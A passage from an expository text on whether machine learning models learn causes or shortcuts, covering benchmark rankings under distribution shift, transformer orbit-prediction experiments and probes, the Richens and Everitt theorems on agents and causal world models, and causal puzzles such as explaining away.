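The two-feature example shows why. The table gives the mean squared errors of three models that use the rule (1 − b)X + bS with different weights b. As before, s is the strength of the link from the outcome to S.

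| Weight b on S | Training domain, s = 1 | Mild shift, s = 0.7 | Reversal, s = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 3.50 |

The model that is best in training is still the best under the mild shift, as accuracy on the line would suggest, but the models rank in the opposite order under the reversal. A benchmark with only the mild shift would favour the model that depends most on S and would not show how badly that model fails if the link reverses.

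Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* reports that a team found accuracy on the line in many of the image datasets it examined from DomainBed and WILDS, two popular benchmark collections. Nastl and Hardt's tasks come mainly from a different collection, of tabular data, but their results show a similar pattern, in that the set of features that was most accurate in domain was also the most accurate out of domain.

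This reply limits what we can conclude from the 16 tasks. If no important correlation reversed in them, they are poor evidence of what happens when one does. But we can't use a test chosen because non-causal features fail in it to estimate how often they fail in practice. Nastl and Hardt used differences between regions, schools and groups of patients that a deployed model could well encounter. If reversals are rare in such data, that is useful to know, whether or not the benchmark is misspecified.

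Reversals occur outside specially built examples. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found several real-world datasets in which models with better in-domain accuracy had worse out-of-domain accuracy.

### Failures hidden in an average

A benchmark's average can also hide harmful reversals. In the following invented example, three models classify 1,000 photographs from a new domain, 300 of which show animals against unusual backgrounds.

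| Model | In-domain accuracy | 700 ordinary photographs | 300 unusual photographs | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 60% | 70.5% |
| B | 85% | 82% | 50% | 72.4% |
| C | 90% | 89% | 40% | 74.3% |

Overall accuracy rises with in-domain accuracy, although the model with the highest in-domain accuracy gets more of the unusual photographs wrong than any other model. In this example we know which photographs are unusual, but real datasets seldom label them.

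*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents OODSelect, a method for finding such subsets automatically. It compares many models and looks for out-of-domain examples on which the usual relation does not hold, using a gradient-based search that improves the selection in small steps. In widely used benchmarks, it found subsets where higher in-domain accuracy went with lower out-of-domain accuracy, some containing more than half of the standard out-of-domain test set.

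Size alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search chooses examples based on the models' mistakes. Suppose one model is right on 80% of examples and another on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. If we discard the 18% of examples that only the better model gets right, 82% of the test set remains. On those examples, the weaker model scores about 98% and the better one about 88%. We have reversed their order without finding any spurious correlation. This is harder with many models at once, but still possible to some extent.

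A subset is more convincing if its examples share something recognisable and the reversal also appears in models not used in the search. Salaudeen and colleagues report that their subsets are semantically coherent, which would be unlikely if they only reflected random mistakes. MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* explains that they also separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, to try to rule out those that are simply difficult. A reversal in a coherent subset is a good reason to suspect a shortcut, but researchers still have to identify the feature and change it to confirm that the models use it.

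Nobody seems to have run this search on the 16 tabular tasks. It could matter most for tasks with large gaps, such as income, where a model that predicts better on average by using employer insurance might do badly for self-employed people.

### Data that could decide the rest

Someone who wants accurate predictions under shifts like the ones in these 16 tasks has little reason to discard a feature just because it is not a cause. This advice still holds after all three replies. Two of them, by Machlanski and colleagues and by Reddy and colleagues, mainly concern why the extra features helped. In the third, Salaudeen and colleagues question whether the advice would hold under harsher shifts. None of this suggests that using more features brought the models closer to the causes, since some of the features that helped were effects of the outcome or stand-ins for something unmeasured.

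The best way to test the theory is to change known features deliberately and see which predictions stay accurate. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) does this with data from experiments that altered the activity of single genes. The task was to predict the activity of a target gene from ten others. In 39 problems, the experiment had altered a gene that causes the target's activity, and the other genes remained good predictors. In a second group, it had altered a gene that was strongly correlated with the target but was not a cause. In that group, a model based on an invariant subset of the genes made less severe mistakes than one trained on all the pooled data. The theory predicts this pattern, although the researchers deliberately chose hard cases for the second group.

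Nastl and Hardt suggest two medical tests. In the first, the pneumonia problem, a model trained on hospital patients has to predict the risk for people treated at home. The second uses records from a hospital that changed its computer system in 2008. Models trained on the raw records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the change, but they lost little accuracy when researchers first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity. That may be because the groups are closer to the causes, or just because they don't depend on how a particular system stores its data.

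Researchers could test the hidden-confounder explanation on a dataset that records a suspected confounder, such as each state's rules for food stamps. They could train models with and without it. If Reddy and colleagues are right, the other non-causal features should help much less once the model has the confounder.

Measuring how often harmful reversals happen requires a different kind of data. Because both sides can find examples that support their view, researchers would need to follow many deployed models, chosen before anyone knew how they would perform, and count the cases in which a non-causal feature made the predictions worse.

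## Planetary orbits: fitting the curve or finding the force

Researchers who simulate a solar system write its law of motion themselves, so they can check directly whether a network that predicts the planets' future positions has also learned the force that moves them. They can't do this with a model of income or diabetes, because nobody knows all the causes of either.

### Two ways to predict a planet

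In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. If the sun is at the origin, the planet is at (x, y) and r is the distance between them, every such ellipse satisfies

r = p − cx − dy

for some fixed numbers p, c and d. Three observed positions give three equations, which are enough to find these numbers and draw the whole ellipse. Kepler also knew how a planet speeds up and slows down along its path, so he could work out where on the ellipse it would be next month. This calculation gives no reason why the planet turns.

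Isaac Newton supplied the reason. The sun attracts the planet with a force

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and G is a constant. The planet therefore accelerates towards the sun at a rate of GM/r², where M is the sun's mass. To predict what happens next, Newton's method needs only the planet's position and velocity, which two recent positions are enough to estimate. Over a short time step Δt,

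next position ≈ 2 · (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) · Δt².

Without the last term, the planet would move in a straight line. Suppose GM is 1 and the planet circles at a distance of 1. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), after a time step of 0.2. A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives the planet's next position, (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places.

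Fitting an ellipse and calculating the orbit from Newton's law of gravity give the same forecast for an undisturbed planet, because the inverse-square law makes its orbit an ellipse. If another star passes by, the old ellipse no longer predicts the planet's path, but Newton's law still does if the forecaster adds the star's pull. A network that had learned the planets' states and the law that governs them would have a world model, meaning an internal representation of the states and rules that generate the data.

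### Good positions, poor forces

For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a star. The network received positions at regular intervals, without masses, velocities or forces, and learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999).

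They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on the planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, but it predicted the force at the other points poorly. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They described the results using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One formula gave the force as the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass and did not include distance. When a simple model was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law from that model's predictions every time.

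Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so getting five different, strange ones suggests that the network's predictions follow no simple law. It doesn't show that the network contains five laws. The comparison with the simple model is more informative than the formulas, because it shows that a learner with the right variables could have succeeded.

### The inductive bias probe

Many rules fit any small dataset, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to choose some of them over others. Vafa and colleagues devised an inductive bias probe to test whether a network tends to choose rules that depend on the true state. Unlike the probes that researchers used on X-ray networks, which leave the network unchanged, this one retrains it:

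1. Choose a world model, which assigns a state to every input.
2. Create many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state, for example by giving each state a random 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Collect every copy's predictions for the same new inputs.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs. Inputs that share a state should get the same prediction from each copy, and inputs with different states should often get different ones.

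One of their test cases is a walker on a line of five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and the input is a list of moves. The inputs "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to position 2, so they share a state. "Right, right" leads to position 3. The table shows invented predictions from two networks after fine-tuning on four datasets. One network tracks the position, and the other uses the last move.

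| Dataset | Tracks position: "right" | "right, right, left" | "right, right" | Uses last move: "right" | "right, right, left" | "right, right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network that tracks position always gives the same answer for the two inputs that lead to position 2. It gives different answers for positions 2 and 3 in half of the datasets, which is the most that random outputs allow on average. In half of the datasets, the network that uses the last move gives different answers for the two inputs that lead to position 2. It always gives the same answer for "right" and "right, right".

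Vafa and colleagues rescaled both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on the five-position walk always ranked a legal move highest, but scored only 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. An older type of network scored 0.78 and 0.92.

The researchers also tested networks trained on the move lists from 20 million games of Othello, a board game. The transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for the same network without that training, so learning to predict moves had not made it more likely to use the board. The trained networks seemed to group together boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers had the networks reconstruct the whole board, the result often had pieces in the wrong places but still allowed the right set of moves. This is understandable, since training had rewarded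 only predicting the next move.

Because planets' states vary continuously, the researchers compared the orbit network with a model that received the true state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

### Whether fine-tuning destroys the evidence

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object that fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and applied linear probes to the network before fine-tuning. On orbits outside the training range, the probes recovered the inverse-square pattern with a correlation above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the deeper layers lost information about speed and distance, which change along an orbit, and the network came to rely on constants such as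 mass.

This is good evidence that the original network contained more information about the force than its fine-tuned predictions showed. But people usually adapt such networks by fine-tuning them, and a network that loses this information while learning a task about force is not much help with that task. Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuned results can overstate what the original network learned. In a supernova simulation, fine-tuned networks scored well even though the original network had failed to learn to predict the explosion.

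### How much of the past the network sees

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network started with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that a probe could recover the coordinates from the trained network's representations of these symbols with an R² of only 0.86. In those representations, a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. This inaccuracy makes it hard to work out distances, and therefore forces.

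They gave the network ordinary numbers instead. But small errors then built up as the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew off. They solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with errors. With the best amount of noise, this version predicted more accurately than the version with bins at every training size they tried.

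These changes alone did not produce Newton's method. Newton's law relates the next position to the current and previous ones, so Liu and colleagues varied how many past positions the network could see. They then used linear probes to look for the force and for the quantities that define the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes. The table shows the highest R² across all layers.

| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
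|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given two positions seemed to compute the force, as Newton did. The network given 100 positions seemed to fit the ellipse, as Kepler did, and it made more accurate long-range predictions.

Liu and colleagues attribute that accuracy to the ellipse method's resistance to noise, and a rough calculation supports this explanation. If each position has a random error of 0.1 in each coordinate, the amount of noise that worked best in training, a velocity estimated from two positions 0.2 time units apart has an error of about 0.7. A planet circling at a distance of 1 moves at a speed of 1, so this error is large. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of the error.

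In this experiment, more inputs improved accuracy but made the network less likely to learn the mechanism. The network that fitted ellipses described the orbits correctly, since every orbit in the data was an ellipse. It was not using a spurious correlation either. Old positions affect the next one only through the planet's current position and velocity, but they are useful as extra measurements of an orbit that never changes. In the flu forecasts, by contrast, conditions kept changing, and relying on the latest figure worked well.

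Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism would cope better with unfamiliar conditions, but that depends on what changes. If a collision knocked the planet onto a new path, the network given two positions would soon receive only positions from the new path, while the inputs to the network given more positions would include old ones for a long time. But if the star's mass doubled, the network given two positions would fail. GM was 1 in every training orbit, so the network only had to learn the acceleration at each distance. Two positions do not reveal a new mass, but a third would help by showing how sharply the path bends. The choice of two positions also relied on knowing Newton's laws in advance.

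Later work suggests that the arrangement of the inputs matters more than their number. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) tested neural networks on grids of black and white cells, where each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and on how many of its eight neighbours are black. The networks were given eight frames that followed an unfamiliar rule and had to predict the next eight. A convolutional network got 96.3% of the cells right but completed only 18.9% of the sequences without a mistake.

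A small transformer completed 25.8%. When Guo and Liu gave each cell a copy of its neighbourhood from the previous frame, the figure rose to 99.9%. A standard transformer about 40 times as large completed 52.7%. The copies added more input for each cell, but they put each situation next to its result, so the network no longer had to learn which earlier cells to connect.

### When motion can reveal the law

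Sometimes no network could find the law, because the data fit more than one. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare inverse-square attraction with a spring-like pull proportional to distance. They choose units in which both laws give an acceleration of 1 at a distance of 1. An object that starts there, moving sideways at a speed of 1, follows the same circle at the same speed under either law, so even an endless, perfect recording of that orbit would fit both laws equally well.

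A different starting point can distinguish the two laws. If the experimenter releases the object from rest at a distance of 2, its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the inverse-square law and 2 under the spring law. After 0.4 time units, its distance from the centre is 1.98 under the inverse-square law and 1.84 under the spring law. If measurements have a random error of 0.1, choosing between the laws after one release gives the wrong answer about 25% of the time, but after 16 releases the error rate is only 0.3%. Repeating the circular orbit leaves the error rate at 50%, however often the experimenter does it. The number of releases needed also depends on when the experimenter measures the distance. Reaching a 1% error rate takes 179 releases when measuring at 0.2 time units, but only three at 0.6.

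This kind of ambiguity does not explain the poor force predictions in Vafa and colleagues' experiment. Their orbits varied in size and shape, and under the spring law the sun would be at the centre of each ellipse instead of at a focus.

However, a planet's path around a heavy star does not reveal the planet's mass, because its acceleration does not depend on that mass. The force on the planet is proportional to its mass, so the network could not determine the size of the force from the path alone. But for the planets of our solar system, the predictions were still poor when the researchers removed the mass by dividing the forces in each orbit by the largest one. They also found nearly the same results with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose distances from their common centre reveal the ratio of the masses.

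### Adding physics to the training

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and the long history of past positions but added physics to the training. One version also had to predict angular momentum, which stays constant when a planet orbits under the pull of a single star. This version did better than the standard network in all five training runs, with an average mean squared error in position of 0.14 compared with 0.86 (distances are in multiples of the Earth-sun distance). Part of the benefit may have come from the angular momentum labels, which carry extra information about mass and velocity. When both networks received masses and velocities as inputs, the one that predicted angular momentum did better in only three of five runs.

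In another version, the researchers built in a calculation based on the distances and relative motions of the bodies. This reduced the average error in position from 0.20 to 0.06, but angular momentum, which should stay constant, varied more in the predicted orbits.

Christou and colleagues also repeated the force test with 25 labelled forces per orbit. They scored each prediction by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, which is 1 for a perfect match. The standard network averaged 0.34. The best version averaged 0.54, equivalent to being off by about 57 degrees every time. This version predicted positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its internal representation of a planet would change as the planet moved. When the star's mass doubled, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41. The added structure helped in this test, but the network's predictions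 were still far from Newton's law, and these force results come from a single training run.

### Video models and swinging lamps

Video generators face a harder version of the problem, since they have to work out positions from pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, fine-tuned six of them on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Training rewarded the models for matching the videos and included no penalty for breaking physical laws. The researchers then tested three effects:

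- The lamp swings most when the shaking matches its natural rhythm.
- The rigid rod keeps the lamp on a circular arc.
- Wide swings take longer than narrow ones.

A swing that reaches an angle of θ radians takes roughly T₀(1 + θ²/16), where T₀ is the time for a very small swing. A swing of 60 degrees takes 7.1% longer than one of 10 degrees.

All six generators reproduced the response to the rhythm of the shaking, and five reproduced all three effects after seeing two seconds of motion. The longer period of wide swings is an especially hard test, because it accounted for only 0.74% of the lamp's squared displacement in the training videos. To check for copying, Li and colleagues replaced the two seconds of motion with a swing whose period did not depend on its width, and most of the effect remained.

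Given a single picture of a lamp at 60 degrees, some generators left it frozen in the air. Only Wan reproduced the longer period, in three of four runs. A single picture shows where the lamp is but not how fast it is moving, just as one position does not reveal a planet's velocity. A model can therefore appear not to have learned a law when it has only failed to infer the starting state.

Accuracy on familiar examples was again a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones. Two models trained from scratch on the same data had about half of Wan's error on similar videos. But when these models started from a single picture at a wide angle, they could not preserve the lamp's shape, and they merged scenes of several lamps into one central object. Wan handled sudden events poorly. In its videos of a block rocking on the floor, the block lost only about 31% as much speed on impact as it should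 have.

### Quantities that a network contains but may not use

The lamp tests measure only a model's behaviour, whereas the probes in the orbit experiments examine its internal activity. A quantity that a probe can detect may play no part in the model's prediction. Vafa and colleagues cite this limitation in favour of their own test, and Liao and Cao (2026) demonstrate it with an intervention in *The Objective Decides*. They find the direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a quantity such as energy, replace the activity along it with the value from a different state, and let the network make its next prediction. If the network uses the quantity, the prediction should change accordingly.

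A probe could read the energy almost perfectly from the internal activity of a network that predicted a pendulum's motion, but overwriting the energy there had practically no effect on the predicted next state. A second readout, trained to predict the pendulum's highest point from the same activity, responded strongly to the same change. In a network for orbits under an inverse-square force, the probe's R² for energy was 0.80, and overwriting the energy again made no difference to the next prediction.

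The lack of an effect is not conclusive, because Liao and Cao overwrote only one direction and the network may store the same quantity in several places. Their result also concerns energy, which a network does not need to predict the next position. The next position does depend on the acceleration, so the network with two positions must account for it in some way, but an R² of 0.999 does not prove that its prediction uses the representation the probe found. Overwriting the force in that network would test this directly.

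Researchers have measured readability and influence separately in video generators too. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) describes adding noise to each of the 30 blocks of layers in a version of Wan. The early blocks had the strongest influence on how physically plausible the motion was, but later blocks also affected it.

A network can even represent the present state perfectly and still predict badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, added noise to the transitions of an exact simulator of a cart with a pole on it. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but an agent that planned with the simulator earned less reward. In other tests, some agents that learned their own internal models from images earned high rewards even though their predictions departed from reality within a few steps. When the researchers removed the parts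 of one such agent that estimated rewards and chose actions, it had to plan with its learned dynamics alone, and its performance on the pendulum and the cart dropped sharply.

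## What success under many changes proves

The orbit network predicted planets' positions without the force law, but its orbits all followed the same rules. If a system kept making good decisions however someone altered its world, its success would be harder to explain without causal knowledge. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces this idea to the good regulator theorem of 1970, in which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. They proved something weaker, because their "model" can be a rule that takes the same action in every state. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved the stronger result that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

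### The theorem

An agent here is anything that decides based on what it observes, and its policy π is the rule it follows. The environment consists of variables C₁, …, C_N, some of which the agent may not see. A score U depends on the decision and on some of these variables. Regret is the best possible average score minus the agent's average score.

A causal model consists of a graph showing which variables directly influence which, and the probability of each variable's values given the values paᵢ of its direct causes, P(cᵢ | paᵢ).

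The theorem covers tasks, such as diagnosis, in which the decision does not influence any variable that affects the score. It does not cover driving. It also requires that the best policy depend on how the variables are distributed, since otherwise the agent could act optimally without learning anything about that distribution.

A local intervention σ replaces a variable's value c with f(c), for example by fixing the variable, shifting it or swapping yes and no. The set Σ contains all local interventions on the environment's variables and all random mixtures of them, and it also allows for hiding some of the agent's inputs. The agent knows which intervention has occurred but gets no chance to practise. Suppose that for every σ in Σ,

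E[U | π_σ, σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ, σ] − δ,

where π_σ is the agent's policy after the intervention, π*_σ is the best policy and δ is the limit on regret. If δ = 0, then for almost all such tasks the agent's policies determine the complete causal model of every variable that influences the score, directly or indirectly. If δ is small but not zero, they determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may lack some weak causal links. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects how widely the score varies but never its average.

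Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a causal model has enough information to find a good policy after any of these interventions.

### Recovering probabilities from choices

Suppose an agent must decide whether to treat a patient it cannot examine. It scores 1 for treating an ill patient or leaving a healthy one alone, and 0 otherwise. One intervention exposes everyone to a toxin, and illness then occurs with an unknown probability q. Another prevents illness completely. We tell the agent that the first intervention happens with probability m and the second with probability 1 − m, so the probability of illness is mq.

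Treating then scores mq on average, and not treating scores 1 − mq, so a perfect agent starts treating when mq passes 0.5. If we raise m from zero and the agent switches at m = 0.625, then q = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

If q were below 0.5, the agent would never start treating. In that case we use a second intervention that makes everyone ill, so that the probability of illness is mq + (1 − m), and look for the point where the agent stops treating. Three such experiments might give these results:

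| First intervention | Second intervention | Agent switches at | Probability of illness under the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expose everyone | Prevent illness | m = 0.625 | 0.8 |
| Expose nobody | Cause illness | m = 0.714 | 0.3 |
| Leave exposure alone | Cause illness | m = 0.833 | 0.4 |

The first two rows show that exposure causes illness. From the third, we can work out how common exposure normally is. If a share p of people are exposed, then 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.4, so p = 0.2. We can learn this from the agent's choices even though the score never depended directly on exposure. Richens and Everitt work backwards like this along each causal path, using the probabilities they have already found to calculate the next one.

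We can infer q less exactly from the behavior of an imperfect agent. The average scores for treating and not treating differ by |2mq − 1|, so an agent with a regret of up to 0.05 can switch anywhere between mq = 0.475 and mq = 0.525. If it switches at m = 0.625, we know only that q is between 0.76 and 0.84. If exposure raised the risk only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82, this agent could behave as if exposure made no difference.

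### Knowing causes and using effects

An agent with causal knowledge can still use symptoms to make predictions. The worst-case theorem for causal predictors favours rules based only on causes because it requires one fixed rule for every intervention, whereas Richens and Everitt's agent can change its rule. In the earlier example with a cause X and an effect S, an agent that knew the link to S had reversed could flip the sign of its weight on S and still predict better than from X alone.

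Correlations alone are not enough to succeed under many changes. Suppose the agent can now see whether patients cough, and it treats those who do because coughing usually accompanies illness. If a drug makes everyone cough, 40% of the coughing patients are ill. If the agent still treats everyone who coughs, it scores 0.4, whereas treating nobody would score 0.6.

### Weaknesses in the argument

High accuracy on one test set falls far short of the theorem's condition. If an experimenter can leave each of ten yes-or-no variables alone, reverse it, fix it at yes or fix it at no, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million, not counting mixtures of them. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have learned some of the causal model. This is plausible, but the theorem does not establish how much of the model they would have learned. One of their examples is a doctor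 who moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. A doctor who copes there probably knows something about how the treatment affects symptoms, but may know little about other causes of the same disease.

*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that real agents have to detect changes through their senses, whereas the theorem's agent learns directly which intervention has occurred. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to an unknown change is strictly harder, so an agent that could do it would also have to know the causal model.

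That reply is logically sound, but it makes the theorem apply to fewer real agents. In the example with X and S, an agent that sees only the features cannot tell whether noise was added to the outcome or to S, so it cannot choose the best rule for each case. An agent can therefore know the causal model perfectly and still fail the condition if it doesn't know which change occurred.

The other objection, which seems right, is that the theorem concerns behaviour, so calling the result a "world model" is misleading. Someone can work out a causal model from the agent's choices even if no part of the agent represents one. The person asking the questions also chooses the variables, and could describe the same patients in terms of blood pressure and salt intake or in terms of diet and life expectancy. A table listing the best policy for each intervention would satisfy the theorem. Such a table would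 be impractically large, which is a reason to expect something more compact in a real system, but the theorem itself doesn't establish this.

The theorem also does not show that training will produce such an agent. Suppose that in the training records, 20% of people are exposed to the toxin, and illness occurs in 80% of them and 30% of the rest. These records fit equally well with a world where exposure causes illness and one where illness leads people to take a medicine containing the toxin. If someone then exposes everybody, 80% will be ill in the first world and 40% in the second, so the agent should treat people in only one of the two worlds. Even with more records of the same kind, the agent could not tell which world it is in.

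Varied training helps, but when there are few environments, a model that uses shortcuts can still outperform one that follows the causal mechanisms, according to *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025). The number of environments needed to reverse this advantage is an open problem.

### New goals in the same environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). In this paper, a world model is an approximation of these transition probabilities. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that other researchers use the term for anything from video generators to learned simulators.

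A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then reveal each transition probability P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Suppose P is 0.8 and the goals have up to 101 steps. If the agent does at least 90% as well as possible, the error is at most 0.06. If it does only half as well as possible, the error is still at most 0.08. So an agent that often fails at long tasks may still have to know its environment well.

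The proof again uses the point where the agent switches goals. Suppose a robot will push a stiff door ten times, and the door opens with probability 0.8 on each push. Before pushing, the robot must choose between the goal that the door opens at most r times and the goal that it opens more than r times. When r is 7, "more than 7" is the better choice, with a 68% chance of success. When r is 8, "at most 8" is better, with a 62% chance. If the robot switches between these two values, we can infer that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.74 and 0.84, and more pushes would narrow this range.

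Agents that pursue only immediate results do not need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices on one-step goals are not enough to bound the transition probabilities. For example, an agent should pull the lever that is more likely to open a door, whether the two levers' chances are 90% and 20% or 30% and 20%.

In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The error shrank as agents learned to handle longer goals.

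The range of an agent's goals matters as well as their length. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an agent that maximises a single reward. If we initially know nothing about an environment with 20 states and five actions, learning the agent's best policy gives us 20 × log₂5, or about 46, bits of information about it. This is very little, since the environment can have 1,900 independent transition probabilities.

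Coping with new goals also requires less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. A sailor who cannot move a barometer's needle directly can plan any voyage by knowing how the barometer and the weather change together, without knowing whether forcing the needle down would bring a storm. The sailor would need to know that to cope with a tampered barometer.

### Extensions

Later work removes several of the restrictions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the 2024 theorem to agents whose actions change their environment, such as factory robots. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose partly at random or see only part of the environment. An agent that chooses partly at random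 must still learn about its environment, but the model recovered from it is less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that the theorem holds with a much smaller set of goals.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on regret for every goal with a limit on average regret. The agent bets on which of two outcomes will happen. If the chances are 80% and 20%, always betting on the less likely outcome lowers the success rate from 80% to 20%, a loss of 75%. An agent whose regret on such bets averages 7.5% can therefore make that choice only 10% of the time. If the chances are 51% and 49%, the agent can make it every time and lose only about 4%. Low average regret therefore requires the agent to know which outcome is more likely when the chances differ clearly, but not when they differ slightly.

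An agent can perform perfectly on these bets without knowing counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in the same case after a different action. If each of two drugs cures half of all patients, an agent can know both rates without knowing whether a patient who did not recover on the first drug would have recovered on the second. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

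These results are easy to overstate. The 2025 theorem implies that a sufficiently capable agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that developers should build a separate model to supply it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate AI agents' environments, cites the theorem as establishing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), models given the causal graph did no better out of domain than models without it when both had the same data and saw the whole environment. The graph did help when they saw only part of the environment.

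### Checking a real system

To test whether a system meets the condition of the 2024 theorem, an experimenter would change the relevant variables separately and in combination, tell the system about each change, and compare its decisions with the best possible ones. The system must not train on the new conditions first. Finding the best decision usually requires a simulator or a randomised trial. The 16 tabular tasks fall far short of this test because each had only one test domain and nobody told the models what had changed.

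One bad failure is enough to rule out a strict limit on regret. Suppose we tell a pneumonia model that the hospital will now send patients with asthma home, and the model still estimates their risk of death at 5% when the true figure is 30%. If its decisions rely on that estimate, it fails. The failure would not prove that the model has no causal knowledge, since Richens and colleagues note that an agent can have a good world model and still plan badly.

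No number of successes can prove that the system would handle every change. If it handles 300 randomly chosen interventions without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than about 1% of interventions chosen the same way, but any failures might all involve the same missing causal link. Nayebi's condition is easier to check because it concerns average performance, which can be estimated from a sample. But it covers new goals in an unchanged environment, so meeting it would not show that a medical model could work in a new hospital.

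Language models are unusually easy to test this way because an experimenter can describe an intervention in words. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* suggests, for example, telling a model that someone's diet has changed and inferring from its decisions what it assumes about causes.

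## Causal puzzles: people and language models compared

Psychologists can give language models the same causal puzzles they give people, because both can answer questions in words. Both start from the same few facts, so differences in their answers reflect how they reason rather than how many features they can handle. Some puzzles state the causes and ask what follows from them, while others ask the learner to find the causes by experiment.

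### Two causes of one effect

The simplest puzzle has two independent causes of a single effect. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, use an imaginary island where bites from several types of mosquito, including Reb and Mar, can cause Ling fever. Suppose that Reb and Mar each bite 20% of visitors, independently of each other, and that each type's bite causes the fever with a probability of 50%. Nothing else causes it. A visitor bitten by both types escapes the fever only if neither bite causes it, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, so 75% of these visitors fall ill. For 100 visitors, the average numbers are:

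| Bites | Visitors | With fever | Without fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reb and Mar | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Reb only | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Mar only | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Neither | 64 | 0 | 64 |

If we know nothing about a visitor, the probability of a Mar bite is 20%. If the visitor has the fever, the probability rises to 11/19, or 58%. If we then find a Reb bite, the probability falls to 3/11, or 27%, because the Reb bite could account for the fever by itself. This fall is called explaining away. If we instead find that Reb did not bite the visitor, Mar must have caused the fever, and the probability of a Mar bite rises to 100%.

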